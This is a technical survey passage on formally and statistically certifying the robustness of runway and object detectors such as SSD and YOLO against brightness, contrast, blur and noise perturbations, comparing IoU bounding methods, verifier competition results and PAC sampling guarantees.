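Cohen and colleagues also tested the runway network on a series of images from one landing approach. They allowed a brightness change of 0.002, half a grey level, and computed the bounds with CROWN. The change had only a slight effect in most of the images they display, but when the aircraft was far from the runway, the lower bound on the IoU dropped to 0.34. They conclude that their "toy model" is unstable at long range and call this a design flaw.

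The 0.34 is a bound the verifier computed, not the IoU of a box the network produced. Without a counterexample image, it shows only that this method could not prove stability.

The same pixel error also lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one, which could explain much of the drop. Suppose the distant runway's box measured 14 by 5 pixels and the network's original prediction was perfect. An uncertainty of 1.4 pixels in each edge would give a lower limit on IoU of about 0.35. For a closer runway with a 44 by 16 box, the same uncertainty would give 0.77.

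The failure also appears to conflict with the 100 per cent CBA that the same paper reports for this brightness change. Both results can be correct if the percentages were calculated without the distant image.

### ImageStars keep the corners linked

The methods so far pass on one interval per coordinate and lose the links between a box's corners. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) introduced a description of image sets that can preserve them. An ImageStar contains every image of the form

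x = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where c is a central image, the v's are further images called generators, and the a's are numbers that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A brightness change needs only one generator, while white noise needs one for every pixel value.

Affine layers cause no loss. The verifier applies the weights to the central image and to each generator, adds the constants only to the central image, and leaves the a's unchanged. After the last layer, c and the generators are each a list of four coordinates. For example, the earlier box that shifted sideways has a generator with a 1 for both its left and right edges, so every box in the set keeps the correct width.

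Like branch and bound, the exact algorithm splits the set at every unstable ReLU. If the network violates the property, this algorithm can return a whole set of counterexamples. A faster algorithm keeps a single set by adding a coefficient for each unstable ReLU and confining the output to the triangle around that ReLU's graph. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool that implements both algorithms, reports that ReLU and max-pooling layers take most of the time, but the tool has handled VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with over 100 million parameters.

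Sayak Chowdhury, Hardik Khandelwal and Meenakshi D'Souza extended this approach to detectors in *Robustness Verification for Object Detection using Set-Based Reachability Analysis*. Chowdhury presented the paper at ICANN, a neural network conference, according to *Publication Lounge* (2025), a newsletter from their institute, IIITB. Brückner and colleagues, who developed a competing method, say that researchers have tried this verifier only on toy models and that it doesn't support anchor boxes or multi-scale detection heads.

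Optimal_IoU cannot use the links between box coordinates in an ImageStar's output, because it accepts only four separate intervals. Minimising the IoU over the linked set requires a different method.

### Training for narrow bounds

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for the weakness at long range. One is a safety net, a separate monitor that catches unreliable detections during operation. The other is certified training, which changes the network so that a verifier can prove more about it. They leave certified training of detectors to future work, but the method for classifiers shows what it would involve.

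Gowal and colleagues trained their classifiers to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

κ · (error on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case scores).

IBP computes the worst-case scores by taking the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. Both limits depend on the weights through simple formulas, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten them. Training starts with κ = 1 and a perturbation of size 0, then gradually lowers κ and enlarges the perturbation. Starting with the full-size perturbation would make the bounds too wide to guide training.

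For a detector that outputs one box, the second error could be 1 minus the lowest IoU over the interval set. For the 40 by 20 box, an uncertainty of 2 pixels in each edge gives a lowest IoU of 0.72 and an error of 0.28. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 pixel changes these to 0.855 and 0.145. The lowest IoU always occurs at one of the 16 vertices, whose coordinates are ends of the IBP intervals, so training can backpropagate the error to the weights. Cohen and colleagues argue that their IoU calculation is fast enough for this use.

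But this error cannot guide training once the intervals are too wide. At an uncertainty of 10 pixels, the inner box has no height and the lowest IoU is 0. It stays 0 at 20 pixels or 200, so a small improvement in the weights does not change the error. Since IBP starts with very wide intervals on an ordinary network, training would have to begin with tiny perturbations or penalise the width of the intervals directly.

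Koller and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, carry a whole set of inputs through the network and choose gradients that pull the output set towards its centre. This makes the network more robust and also reduces the error that most verifiers accumulate, because wider sets lead to looser bounds. They report competitive performance from networks that fast algorithms can verify. A penalty on width still needs the ordinary error term beside it, because a detector that returns the same box for every image has intervals of zero width but is useless.

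The closest work on runways is *Towards Certified Object Detectors: Certified Runway Detection Using YOLO*, which Nirala and Sarkar presented at the image processing conference ICIP in 2025. Brückner and colleagues describe its method as "branch-free IBP" and again say that the tests used toy models, without anchors or heads at several scales. This description fits the title, because the original YOLO had a single grid and no anchor boxes. IBP certified nothing in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, so the method probably depends on training that keeps the bounds narrow.

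### Limiting sensitivity by design

Engineers can build a network from layers that cannot amplify a perturbation, instead of penalising wide bounds during training. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to SSD and measured the detector's resistance to attacks on several datasets, including LARD, but issued no certificates.

Their design rests on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly a network g can react to a change δ in its input. The network has Lipschitz constant L if

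‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every image x and every change δ, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an affine layer, the smallest valid L is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so a network made entirely of layers with L = 1 also has L = 1.

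To meet this limit, Lébé and colleagues keep all the singular values of each matrix close to 1. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value would also work, but the smaller singular values would then weaken the training signal at every layer. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to 0. They also replace all but one max-pooling layer with a root of summed squares, and the remaining layer has a constant of 3. A network built this way can't start from pretrained weights, which may lower its accuracy on clean images.

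A single number, the temperature τ, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The training error for the class scores f(x) is

(1/τ) · CE(τf(x), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, and y is the correct class. When τ is small, the error keeps falling noticeably until the correct class leads by a wide margin, and a small perturbation cannot overturn a wide margin in a network with a low Lipschitz constant. When τ is large, a narrow lead is enough, and the network can concentrate on getting more images right.

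Lébé and colleagues then attacked LipSSD and an ordinary SSD, using the detectors' gradients to make objects vanish, create false ones, swap labels or displace boxes. The attacks took 40 to 100 steps per image. In one example with ‖δ‖ = 2, the attack erased objects from the ordinary SSD's output, but LipSSD still detected them, although it had not been trained on attacked images. On a 256 × 256 colour image, a budget of 2 is enough to change every value by about 1.15 grey levels, or four values from 0 to full intensity.

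Lipschitz layers also worked well with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images. Lébé and colleagues gave both detectors the same adversarial training on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on attacks not used in training. LipSSD's mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was up to 15 points higher. On LARD and KITTI, a set of street scenes, LipSSD resisted attacks better and largely kept its accuracy on clean images.

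These results are not comparable with the CBA figures of Cohen and colleagues, because attacks tend to overstate robustness and certificates tend to understate it.

Lébé and colleagues explain that box regression, IoU matching and NMS make detectors hard to certify. They left the part of LipSSD that predicts box offsets unconstrained because researchers do not yet know how well Lipschitz networks handle regression. Their bounds therefore apply to the class scores but not to the offsets, which also affect box stability.

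A certificate for the boxes is still conceivable. White noise of 0.0004 on a 256 × 256 colour image has a length ‖δ‖ of at most 0.18, and the layers before the box predictor can amplify it at most threefold, to 0.53. If the box predictor had a Lipschitz constant of 1, no offset could change by more than 0.53. With a 40-pixel anchor and a = 0.1 in the SSD formula, this would limit the shift of the box's centre to 2.1 pixels, without IBP or CROWN. But training did not limit the predictor's Lipschitz constant, and a constant of 10 would allow a shift of up to 21 pixels.

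## Experiments with exhaustive search: from small networks to SSD and YOLO

When a fast lower bound on the IoU is below the threshold, branch and bound can show whether the detector's IoU can actually fall that low or the bound is just loose. Elboher and colleagues applied this kind of search to small networks that output one box, and Brückner and colleagues applied it to SSD and compact YOLO models. The annual competition for verification tools also includes a reduced YOLOv2, but the property to be verified does not involve IoU.

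### The IoU test as extra layers

Most verifiers don't support dividing one varying quantity by another, so Elboher and colleagues remove the division from the IoU test. The union is always positive, which means that the IoU exceeds t exactly when

z = intersection − t · union > 0.

They add layers to the end of the network to compute z from the predicted box. The original layers stay the same, and the verifier must prove that z is positive for every permitted image.

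They describe the new condition as linear, and it is linear in the two areas. But each area is a width times a height, and both can change with the image, so the verifier still has to relax products of variables and the dependency problem remains. Take the earlier 40 by 20 ground-truth box with an uncertainty of 2 pixels in each edge. The shared area is at least 576, and interval arithmetic limits the union to 1280. At t = 0.5 this gives z ≥ 576 − 640 = −64, which leaves the test undecided, as Vanilla_IoU did, although the true minimum of z is 576 − 400 = 176. Elboher and colleagues use alpha-beta-CROWN, which can reduce this loss of precision through linear bounds and splitting.

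The condition on z rules out missed detections. To rule out misclassification too, a verifier must prove that z is positive and the label is correct for every permitted image. It can prove these two requirements separately. The procedure first uses attacks to look for a counterexample to either requirement, then tries to prove both with fast bounds. If these steps are inconclusive, it runs a complete search on each requirement, with a time limit that doubles every round. The procedure stops if it finds a counterexample to either requirement.

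These networks always output one box and every image contains one object, so an overdetection (a box that matches no object) is also a missed object and needs no separate test. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether a detector would add a false box next to a good one.

### Results on small networks

The three networks have the architecture that Cohen and colleagues had used, plus an output for the class label.

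| | Digits (MNIST-OD) | Runways (LARD) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 90 × 90 | 224 × 224 | 64 × 64 |
| Classes | 10 | 1 | 43 |
| Parameters | about 2 million | about 17 million | about 2 million |
| Correct labels | 98.4% | – | 83.2% |
| Mean IoU | 0.864 | 0.52 | 0.732 |

The runway network's mean IoU is barely above the threshold of 0.5, so it probably gets many images wrong without any perturbation. Elboher and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each dataset and don't mention removing such images. Some of the runway counterexamples may therefore be due to the network's inaccuracy rather than its sensitivity to perturbation. Their description of LARD also differs from the original dataset. They describe over 100,000 training images of taxiing, while the original has 14,433 training images of landing approaches.

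They added white noise at 17 levels to each image, for a total of 1,700 queries per dataset. As expected, they could prove more at lower noise levels. Across the five lowest and five highest levels, proofs took 0.011 seconds on average and counterexamples took 0.005 seconds. These averages exclude runs that exceeded five minutes, which made up less than 12 per cent of the total.

Stricter IoU thresholds led to fewer proofs and more counterexamples. On traffic signs with noise of 0.0001, the property was proved for all 100 images at t = 0.5, for 84 at t = 0.6 and for 55 at t = 0.7. With noise of 0.01, the number of counterexamples rose from 4 to 28 to 58 across the same thresholds. Since the network's mean IoU is 0.732, many boxes probably failed the 0.7 threshold before any noise was added.

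They also compared their method with the fast bounds of Cohen and colleagues. The first two rows presumably use plain IBP to bound the coordinates.

| Method | Digits: proved | Refuted | Unknown | Runways: proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla_IoU | 102 | 0 | 578 | 61 | 0 | 659 |
| Optimal_IoU | 182 | 0 | 498 | 90 | 0 | 630 |
| CROWN-IBP and Vanilla_IoU | 207 | 0 | 473 | 235 | 0 | 485 |
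| CROWN-IBP and Optimal_IoU | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN with extra layers | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

The 135 in the last row is probably a misprint for 175. The row's runway figures add up to 680, while those in the other rows add up to 720, and according to the text, the method settled 434 runway queries. A count of 175 would fix both discrepancies.

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settled about 70 per cent more queries than the runner-up. All of that gain comes from counterexamples, which the fast methods don't look for. The search proved fewer properties than CROWN-IBP with the exact formula, with 183 against 240 for digits and at most 175 against 263 for runways. A complete verifier would eventually match those counts, but this one was limited to five minutes per query. Its average times were only 2.7 seconds for digits and 1.6 for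 runways. If all 257 unknown digit queries had used their five minutes, the average would have been over 110 seconds, so either many of those runs stopped early or the average excludes them.

An engineer could run both methods. No query can have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so together they would have settled at least 480 of the 680 digit queries and 522 of the 720 runway queries. The comparison also omits full CROWN, which did far better than CROWN-IBP in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. Elboher and colleagues explain that full CROWN was not supported at their noise sizes.

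### A YOLO benchmark without IoU

The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN contributed a detector to VNN-COMP, the verification competition. It is a YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. The network takes colour images of 52 × 52 pixels, divides them into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object, with confidence above a preset threshold, under every permitted perturbation. Brückner and colleagues add that the queries target specific anchor boxes and class predictions instead of the whole detection pipeline.

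Such a proof does not limit the error in the box. YOLOv2's formula keeps a box's centre inside its grid cell, which is 4 pixels wide here, but the property does not restrict the box's width or height. A box with the right centre, label and confidence could be twice as wide and twice as high as the object and still pass, with an IoU of 0.25. The detector might also report a different box that has a higher confidence.

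The 2025 competition had 72 of these queries. NNV, the tool that implements ImageStars, reported 71 proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN 61, NeuralSAT 52 and PyRAT 40. No tool found a counterexample.

NNV's lead may not consist of proofs. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV now includes a method based on conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of 200 image-classification queries, NNV reported 190 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results conflicted on at least 19 queries. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to one millionth in the counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. NNV may have used the same method for YOLO, where no counterexample was available to expose a mistake. Alpha-beta-CROWN's 61 is therefore a safer figure for the number of proofs.

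Only alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT solved any queries in two related benchmarks. One, CCTSDB-YOLO, lets only two input values vary, and both tools solved all 39 queries, proving 11 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 28. The other, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million input values, as many as a 640 × 640 colour image. Both tools found counterexamples to all six of its queries, so the results don't show whether they can prove properties at that input size.

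Later competitions could include a true IoU requirement more easily. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the language in which benchmark designers write properties. It supports nonlinear operations, so a designer could write the products of widths and heights into the property instead of adding layers to the network. The tools handled most of the benchmarks written in the new version but fell back on the old one for unfamiliar constructs. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition again, ahead of twelve other tools.

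### From anchor offsets to corners

Brückner and colleagues bound the IoU itself for anchor-based detectors, and their method takes advantage of how such detectors build a box. Each offset determines one centre coordinate, the width or the height, always through an increasing function. The YOLO models use different functions from SSD. With σ for the sigmoid, s for the size of a grid cell in pixels, p_x for the cell's position in the grid and p_w for the anchor's width, the horizontal formulas are

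YOLOv2: centre = (σ(o_x) + p_x) · s  and  width = p_w · exp(o_w) · s

YOLOv3: centre = (2σ(o_x) − 0.5 + p_x) · s  and  width = (2σ(o_w))² · p_w · s.

Suppose the verifier has bounded the offsets. Because the functions are increasing, it can put the two ends of each interval into the formula and get the exact interval for the centre or the width. It doesn't need to relax the exponential or the sigmoid. The centre is (z0 + z2)/2 and the width is z2 − z0, so these intervals become linear conditions on the corners:

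2c_min ≤ z0 + z2 ≤ 2c_max  and  w_min ≤ z2 − z0 ≤ w_max.

The vertical coordinates satisfy similar conditions. In the plane of z0 and z2, the permitted boxes form a tilted rectangle. Separate intervals for the corners would describe the upright rectangle around it, which also contains boxes of impossible sizes.

A one-dimensional example shows the gain. Let the true interval be [10, 50], and let the predicted centre lie in [28, 32] and the width in [38, 42]. The left end can then be anywhere from 7 to 13 and the right end anywhere from 47 to 53. If the ends vary independently over these ranges, the lowest IoU is 34/40 = 0.85, for the prediction [13, 47]. The network cannot produce that prediction, because it is 34 pixels wide and the predicted width is at least 38. The worst prediction it can produce is [9, 47], with centre 28 and width 38, or its mirror image. The intersection with the true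 interval is 37 pixels and the union is 41, so the exact minimum IoU is 37/41, or about 0.90.

To find the lowest and highest IoU in two dimensions, Brückner and colleagues list every point where an extreme value can occur. The horizontal plane has 13 such points:

- the four corners of the tilted rectangle;
- up to eight points where one of its four sides meets a line on which z0 or z2 equals its ground-truth value, because the IoU has a kink there;
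- the ground-truth position itself.

The vertical plane has 13 more, which makes 13² = 169 combinations for every anchor-based detector. The verifier discards any that violate the conditions and computes the IoU of the rest.

Finding the lowest IoU requires checking far fewer points. As a box of fixed size slides past the object, the IoU never falls and then rises again. The same is true as a box with a fixed centre grows. The minimum therefore occurs where both centre coordinates, the width and the height are at the ends of their intervals. That leaves 16 boxes to check, the same number as for Optimal_IoU. The other points matter only for the highest IoU, which a verifier needs to refute stability.

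Brückner and colleagues claim that their method is complete when combined with branching, but this depends on what is split, because the intervals still ignore any link between a box's centre and its width. Splitting every unstable neuron makes the network linear in each branch but doesn't restore that link. Splitting the brightness range shrinks all the intervals together and eventually settles every case except one where the lowest IoU is exactly t.

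### Bounding the rest of the detector

Venus, the exact verifier, adds the IoU calculation as an extra layer on top of the network. It bounds the network's outputs by back-substitution, discards the boxes that can't have the highest score and computes IoU limits for the rest. If the result is unknown, it splits the problem and repeats these steps.

YOLOv3 also needed a new relaxation, because it uses LeakyReLU instead of ReLU. LeakyReLU computes max(ax, x), where a is a small slope such as 0.1, so negative inputs shrink instead of becoming 0. When the input lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, as for ReLU, and the lower line can be kx for any slope k from a to 1.

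An earlier verifier always set k = a. Brückner and colleagues prove that the area between the lines is smallest with k = a when u < |l| and k = 1 otherwise, which matches CROWN's rule for ReLU. For a = 0.1 and inputs from −2 to 5, using k = 1 instead of k = a reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3. They can also tune k by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLU.

### Results for SSD and YOLO

Brückner and colleagues tested each model on 50 images. They trained SSD and YOLOv3 on LARD and randomly picked test images that the detector got right. The YOLOv2 model came from VNN-COMP, and its 50 images came from Pascal VOC and contain a single object each.

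The models are small by current standards. The YOLOv3 version is YOLOv3-tiny, which has 8.7 million parameters. For a 128 × 128 pixel image, its two grids have 64 and 16 cells. Each cell has three anchors, so the model outputs 240 boxes, compared with 8,732 for a standard SSD.

This table gives the number of images, out of 50, for which the search proved stability. The columns are perturbation sizes.

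| Model | Perturbation | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 48 | 45 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Contrast | 49 | 47 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 36 | 28 |
| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
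| | Motion blur, 0° | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 23 | 12 |
| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| | Motion blur, 0° | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The search refuted stability for all the other images except three, where it ran out of time on SSD with a brightness change of 0.5. For SSD with a change of 0.1, it proved stability for 40 images and refuted it for 10, leaving none undecided. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. Cohen and colleagues certified only two thirds of the images for their toy runway network at two grey levels, but they used a different network and larger images, so the search does not explain the whole gap.

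These verdicts took a lot of computation. The SSD queries at 0.1 took 12 minutes on average on a machine with a 16-core processor and an RTX 5090 graphics card. Queries were usually slowest at intermediate perturbation sizes, because small perturbations need little splitting and very large ones quickly produce a counterexample. With a brightness change of 1.0, the average SSD query took 6 seconds.

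Every model failed on all 50 images at a contrast change of 1.0, presumably because this range includes multiplying every pixel by 0, which gives a black image. At a brightness change of 1.0, the search proved 28 images stable for YOLOv3. The perturbation set therefore probably contains pixel values far outside the range that a camera can record. If values were capped at the top of the normal range, the image would turn completely white and YOLOv3 could hardly find the runway. Without the cap, the differences between neighbouring pixels survive, so the network can still detect the runway.

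Motion blur had little effect on YOLOv3. Brückner and colleagues blurred the images with a kernel 5 pixels wide, in four directions. At full strength, between 43 and 49 of the 50 images were stable, depending on the direction and resolution.

Higher resolution made YOLOv3 more accurate but less robust. Its average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 98.8 per cent at 128 × 128 and 86.6 per cent at 64 × 64. However, with a brightness change of 0.3, the 128 × 128 model was stable on 42 images and the 64 × 64 model on all 50. Each model was tested only on images it had initially got right, so the 64 × 64 model's perfect score doesn't reflect its lower accuracy.

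None of these experiments used white noise. Brightness and contrast each have one free parameter, as does blur if its size sets how far the image moves from sharp to fully blurred. The high success rates therefore do not carry over to the noise experiments of Elboher and colleagues.

### The price of average pooling

Ordinary SSD and YOLO models shrink their feature maps with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with average pooling in SSD and YOLOv3. A verifier has to relax and split a maximum, but it can bound an average without relaxation because averaging is an affine function.

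They measured the effect by training a second YOLOv3 with max pooling at 64 × 64 pixels. It had almost the same average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (86.9 per cent against 86.6) but was far harder to verify. Each query had a time limit of 30 minutes.

| Perturbation | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 50 proved; 20 s on average | 41 proved, 9 timed out; 970 s |
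| Brightness 0.3 | 50 proved; 56 s | 15 proved, 2 refuted, 33 timed out; 1,602 s |
| Contrast 0.3 | 50 proved; 39 s | 6 proved, 44 timed out; 1,751 s |
| Motion blur 0.3, 0° | 50 proved; 17 s | 50 proved; 347 s |

An engineer who wants a verifiable detector therefore has good reason to choose average pooling from the start. But a proof for the modified network does not apply to an existing detector with max pooling, even if both are equally accurate.

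### Why tighter IoU bounds saved little time

Brückner and colleagues also built the method of Cohen and colleagues into their verifier to see how much their own new IoU bounds contributed. For SSD with a brightness change of 0.02, the gap between the lower and upper IoU bounds was on average 51 to 65 per cent smaller with the new method than with Cohen and colleagues' method, but overall performance was similar. The branch counts below are evidently totals for 50 images, while the times are averages per image.

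| Query | Branches, new bounds | Branches, old bounds | Time, new | Time, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness 0.02 | 370 | 378 | 114 s | 114 s |
| SSD, brightness 0.05 | 1,192 | 1,236 | 405 s | 390 s |
| SSD, brightness 0.1 | 2,027 | 2,103 | 731 s | 739 s |
| SSD, contrast 0.05 | 550 | 562 | 171 s | 164 s |
| YOLOv2, brightness 0.1 | 627 | 639 | 24 s | 24 s |

They explain this with a simple cost model. Suppose the old method needs n branches and the new one avoids s of them. Let c_prop be the time to bound the network in one branch, c_new the time for the new IoU calculation, and Δc its extra time compared with the old one. The total time saved is

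s · (c_new + c_prop) − n · Δc.

The new method is therefore faster only if the share of branches it avoids, s/n, exceeds Δc / (c_new + c_prop). With a brightness change of 0.05, it avoided 3.6 per cent of the branches, but each remaining branch took about 8 per cent longer, so the whole search was slower. Checking 16 boxes for the lower limit instead of 169 might remove some of that extra time.

The model doesn't account for how few branches the new bounds avoided, but the records for individual boxes suggest a reason. The new bounds avoided under 1 per cent of branches where the old limits were less than 0.5 apart, and over 95 per cent where the old limits were further apart. The jump makes sense for a box whose upper limit is close to 1, assuming a threshold of 0.5. Old limits of 0.6 and 1 already prove the property, so a tighter bound adds nothing. Old limits of 0.4 and 1 don't, but halving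 the gap raises the lower limit to 0.7, which is enough to prove it.

About 78 per cent of the recorded limits were less than 0.5 apart. The records also cover every box, including many that are never candidates for the highest score, so the savings of over 95 per cent don't apply to the search as a whole. Some of the splitting was probably unrelated to the IoU, because the verifier also has to split when it can't determine which box ranks first.

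A verifier that searches can compensate for a loose IoU formula with a few more splits, unlike one that computes a single bound per image.

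## Sampling-based certificates for full-size detectors

The largest YOLO network that Brückner and colleagues verified takes 128 × 128-pixel images and outputs 240 boxes. A full-size YOLO takes 640 × 640 images, which have 25 times as many pixels, and its anchor-based versions output 25,200 boxes. For networks of this size, researchers have turned to statistical guarantees based on random samples.

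### Why worst-case proofs stop short

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory on such a network. They do not break this figure down, but linear bounds for white noise would account for it. The network outputs 85 numbers for each box: four coordinates, a confidence and a score for each of the 80 classes in COCO, the dataset of everyday photographs they use. A linear lower bound on one of these numbers has a coefficient for each of the 1,228,800 input values, so the lower bounds for all the boxes have 2.6 trillion coefficients, which take up about 10,500 GB at four bytes each.

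A verifier could process the outputs in batches, which would save memory but not computation. IBP needs little memory, but its intervals would usually be too wide on a network this deep. Proofs about brightness changes also need much less memory, because brightness has a single free parameter. The 5,000 GB requirement is therefore mainly an obstacle to proofs about white noise.

Lébé and colleagues also conclude that formal verification does not yet work for large detectors. One of their examples is Nirala and Sarkar's certified runway detector, which they describe as a modified YOLOv2 that takes 128 × 128 crops of LARD images.

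### What a PAC guarantee claims

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Liu and colleagues start with one image and a probability distribution over its permitted perturbations. In their main experiments, every pixel value changes independently and uniformly by up to a radius ε. They count an object as detected if, after NMS, at least one box has the right class and an IoU of at least t with the ground-truth box. The guarantee is

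P(the detector finds the object on a random perturbed image) ≥ 1 − α, with confidence at least 1 − β.

Here α limits the share of perturbations on which the detector may fail, and β limits the chance that an unlucky sample produces a wrong certificate. The guarantee applies to the original network. Unlike box stability, it accounts for the class, the confidence threshold and NMS. It does not require the well-placed box to have the highest score, and it allows stray boxes.

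### Estimating the output region

The verifier runs the network on 30,000 random perturbations and records the largest change v_j in each output number j. It then draws 5,000 new perturbations and finds the smallest factor c for which no output number j changes by more than c · v_j. The output region contains every output in which each number j lies within c · v_j of its original value.

For example, suppose a left edge moves by up to 2 pixels in the first round and a confidence by up to 0.10. If the second round gives 2.1 pixels and 0.104, the ratios are 1.05 and 1.04. The verifier sets c = 1.05, so the region allows changes of 2.1 pixels and 0.105.

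The second round estimates only one number, c, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of outputs. A result from scenario optimisation, a method for solving problems with infinitely many constraints by sampling some of them, requires

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α.

With α = β = 0.0099, this is 932.4 + 2 + 1,072.4 = 2,006.8, so 2,007 samples are enough. Estimating a separate limit for each of the two million outputs would take about a billion samples.

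The formula is conservative for a single number. The region covers too few perturbations only if all N samples miss the most extreme 0.99 per cent. The probability of this is at most (1 − α)^N, which falls below 0.0099 at 464 samples.

### Verifying NMS over the region

In these experiments, NMS uses a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an overlap threshold of 0.45, and a box can suppress only boxes of its own class. The verifier looks for a candidate that meets two conditions everywhere in the region:

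- It has the right class, a confidence of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least t with the ground-truth box.
- Every box that could suppress it also has an IoU of at least t with the ground-truth box.

If such a candidate exists, NMS keeps either that candidate or a competing box that is also well placed. Suppose two boxes on a truck always have IoUs of at least 0.7 and 0.6, and noise can change which one ranks first. The detector still finds the truck at t = 0.5, whichever box NMS keeps.

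The verifier passes these conditions to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that handles the products of widths and heights. Like Elboher and colleagues, Liu and colleagues avoid division by testing the sign of intersection − m · union. They repeatedly halve the range of m to approximate the lowest IoU. This step averages 4.9 seconds per object because the verifier first discards boxes that cannot affect the result.

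### Removing impossible outputs

Like separate intervals for a box's corners, the region contains combinations that the network never produces. When the verifier finds an output y that violates the conditions, it estimates the distance from y to the nearest real output. If the distance is at most 0.01, the verifier returns "unsafe". Otherwise it removes a ball of that radius around y and checks the remaining region.

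With two million outputs, even real outputs lie far apart, so the distance from y to the nearest sample is too high an estimate. Liu and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far apart real outputs are. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, they find the nearest and farthest of ten others and compute nearest / (farthest − nearest). Let C be the largest of these ratios. If 2,000 fresh samples lie at distances between B and A from y, the estimate is

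d = max{(B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C), 0}.

Suppose real outputs are always 2 to 3 units apart, so C = 2. If y is also 2 to 3 units from the samples, it looks like a real output and d is 0. If y is 10 to 11 units away, d is (10 − 2)/5 = 1.6.

The experiments allow one round of removal, which adds to both error probabilities. The final guarantee covers at least 98 per cent of perturbations with 98 per cent confidence. The calculation of C reuses earlier samples, so each object needs 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 in total. The verifier also returns "unsafe" when it runs out of rounds, so that verdict may come without a counterexample.

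### Results from YOLOv3 to YOLO11

Liu and colleagues tested eight detectors on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. To check the certificates, they ran each detector on a million random perturbations per object. An object presumably counted as robust if the detector found it every time. The table shows four of the detectors at t = 0.5, with the numbers of certified objects calculated from the published rates.

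| Detector | Radius | Robust in the test | Certified | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 360 | 95.7% | 1.3% |
| | 2/255 | 365 | 313 | 85.8% | 0% |
| YOLOv5x | 1/255 | 387 | 368 | 94.8% | 0.7% |
| | 2/255 | 372 | 338 | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 1/255 | 376 | 370 | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| | 2/255 | 361 | 343 | 93.9% | 2.4% |
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 374 | 94.9% | 2.9% |
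| | 2/255 | 379 | 325 | 85.2% | 1.4% |

The true positive rate is the share of robust objects that received a certificate. Across all eight detectors, it ranged from 94.8 to 97.3 per cent at 1/255 and from 85.2 to 93.9 per cent at 2/255. The false positive rate, the share of non-robust objects that received a certificate, never exceeded 3 per cent. A false positive does not necessarily contradict its certificate, because the certificate allows failures on 2 per cent of perturbations.

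The detectors probably missed most of the non-robust objects even without noise. For YOLO11x, doubling the radius raised the number of non-robust objects only from 137 to 148.

Liu and colleagues also adapted the NMS step to rule out stray boxes. They tested this on YOLO11x with three kinds of noise and certified 86 to 92 per cent of the robust cases without a false positive. But they used only ten images, and the percentages are consistent with counts as small as 6 of 7 and 12 of 13.

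### A simpler test with the same guarantee

An engineer can get a PAC guarantee without an output region by running the whole detector on random perturbations and checking whether it finds the object. If the true failure rate is above α, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is less than (1 − α)^N. If 194 runs produce no failure, the engineer can say with 98 per cent confidence that the detector finds the object under at least 98 per cent of perturbations. With 37,000 such runs, the guarantee would cover 99.99 per cent.

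*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares a similar holdout test with scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. All three assume independent samples from a single distribution.

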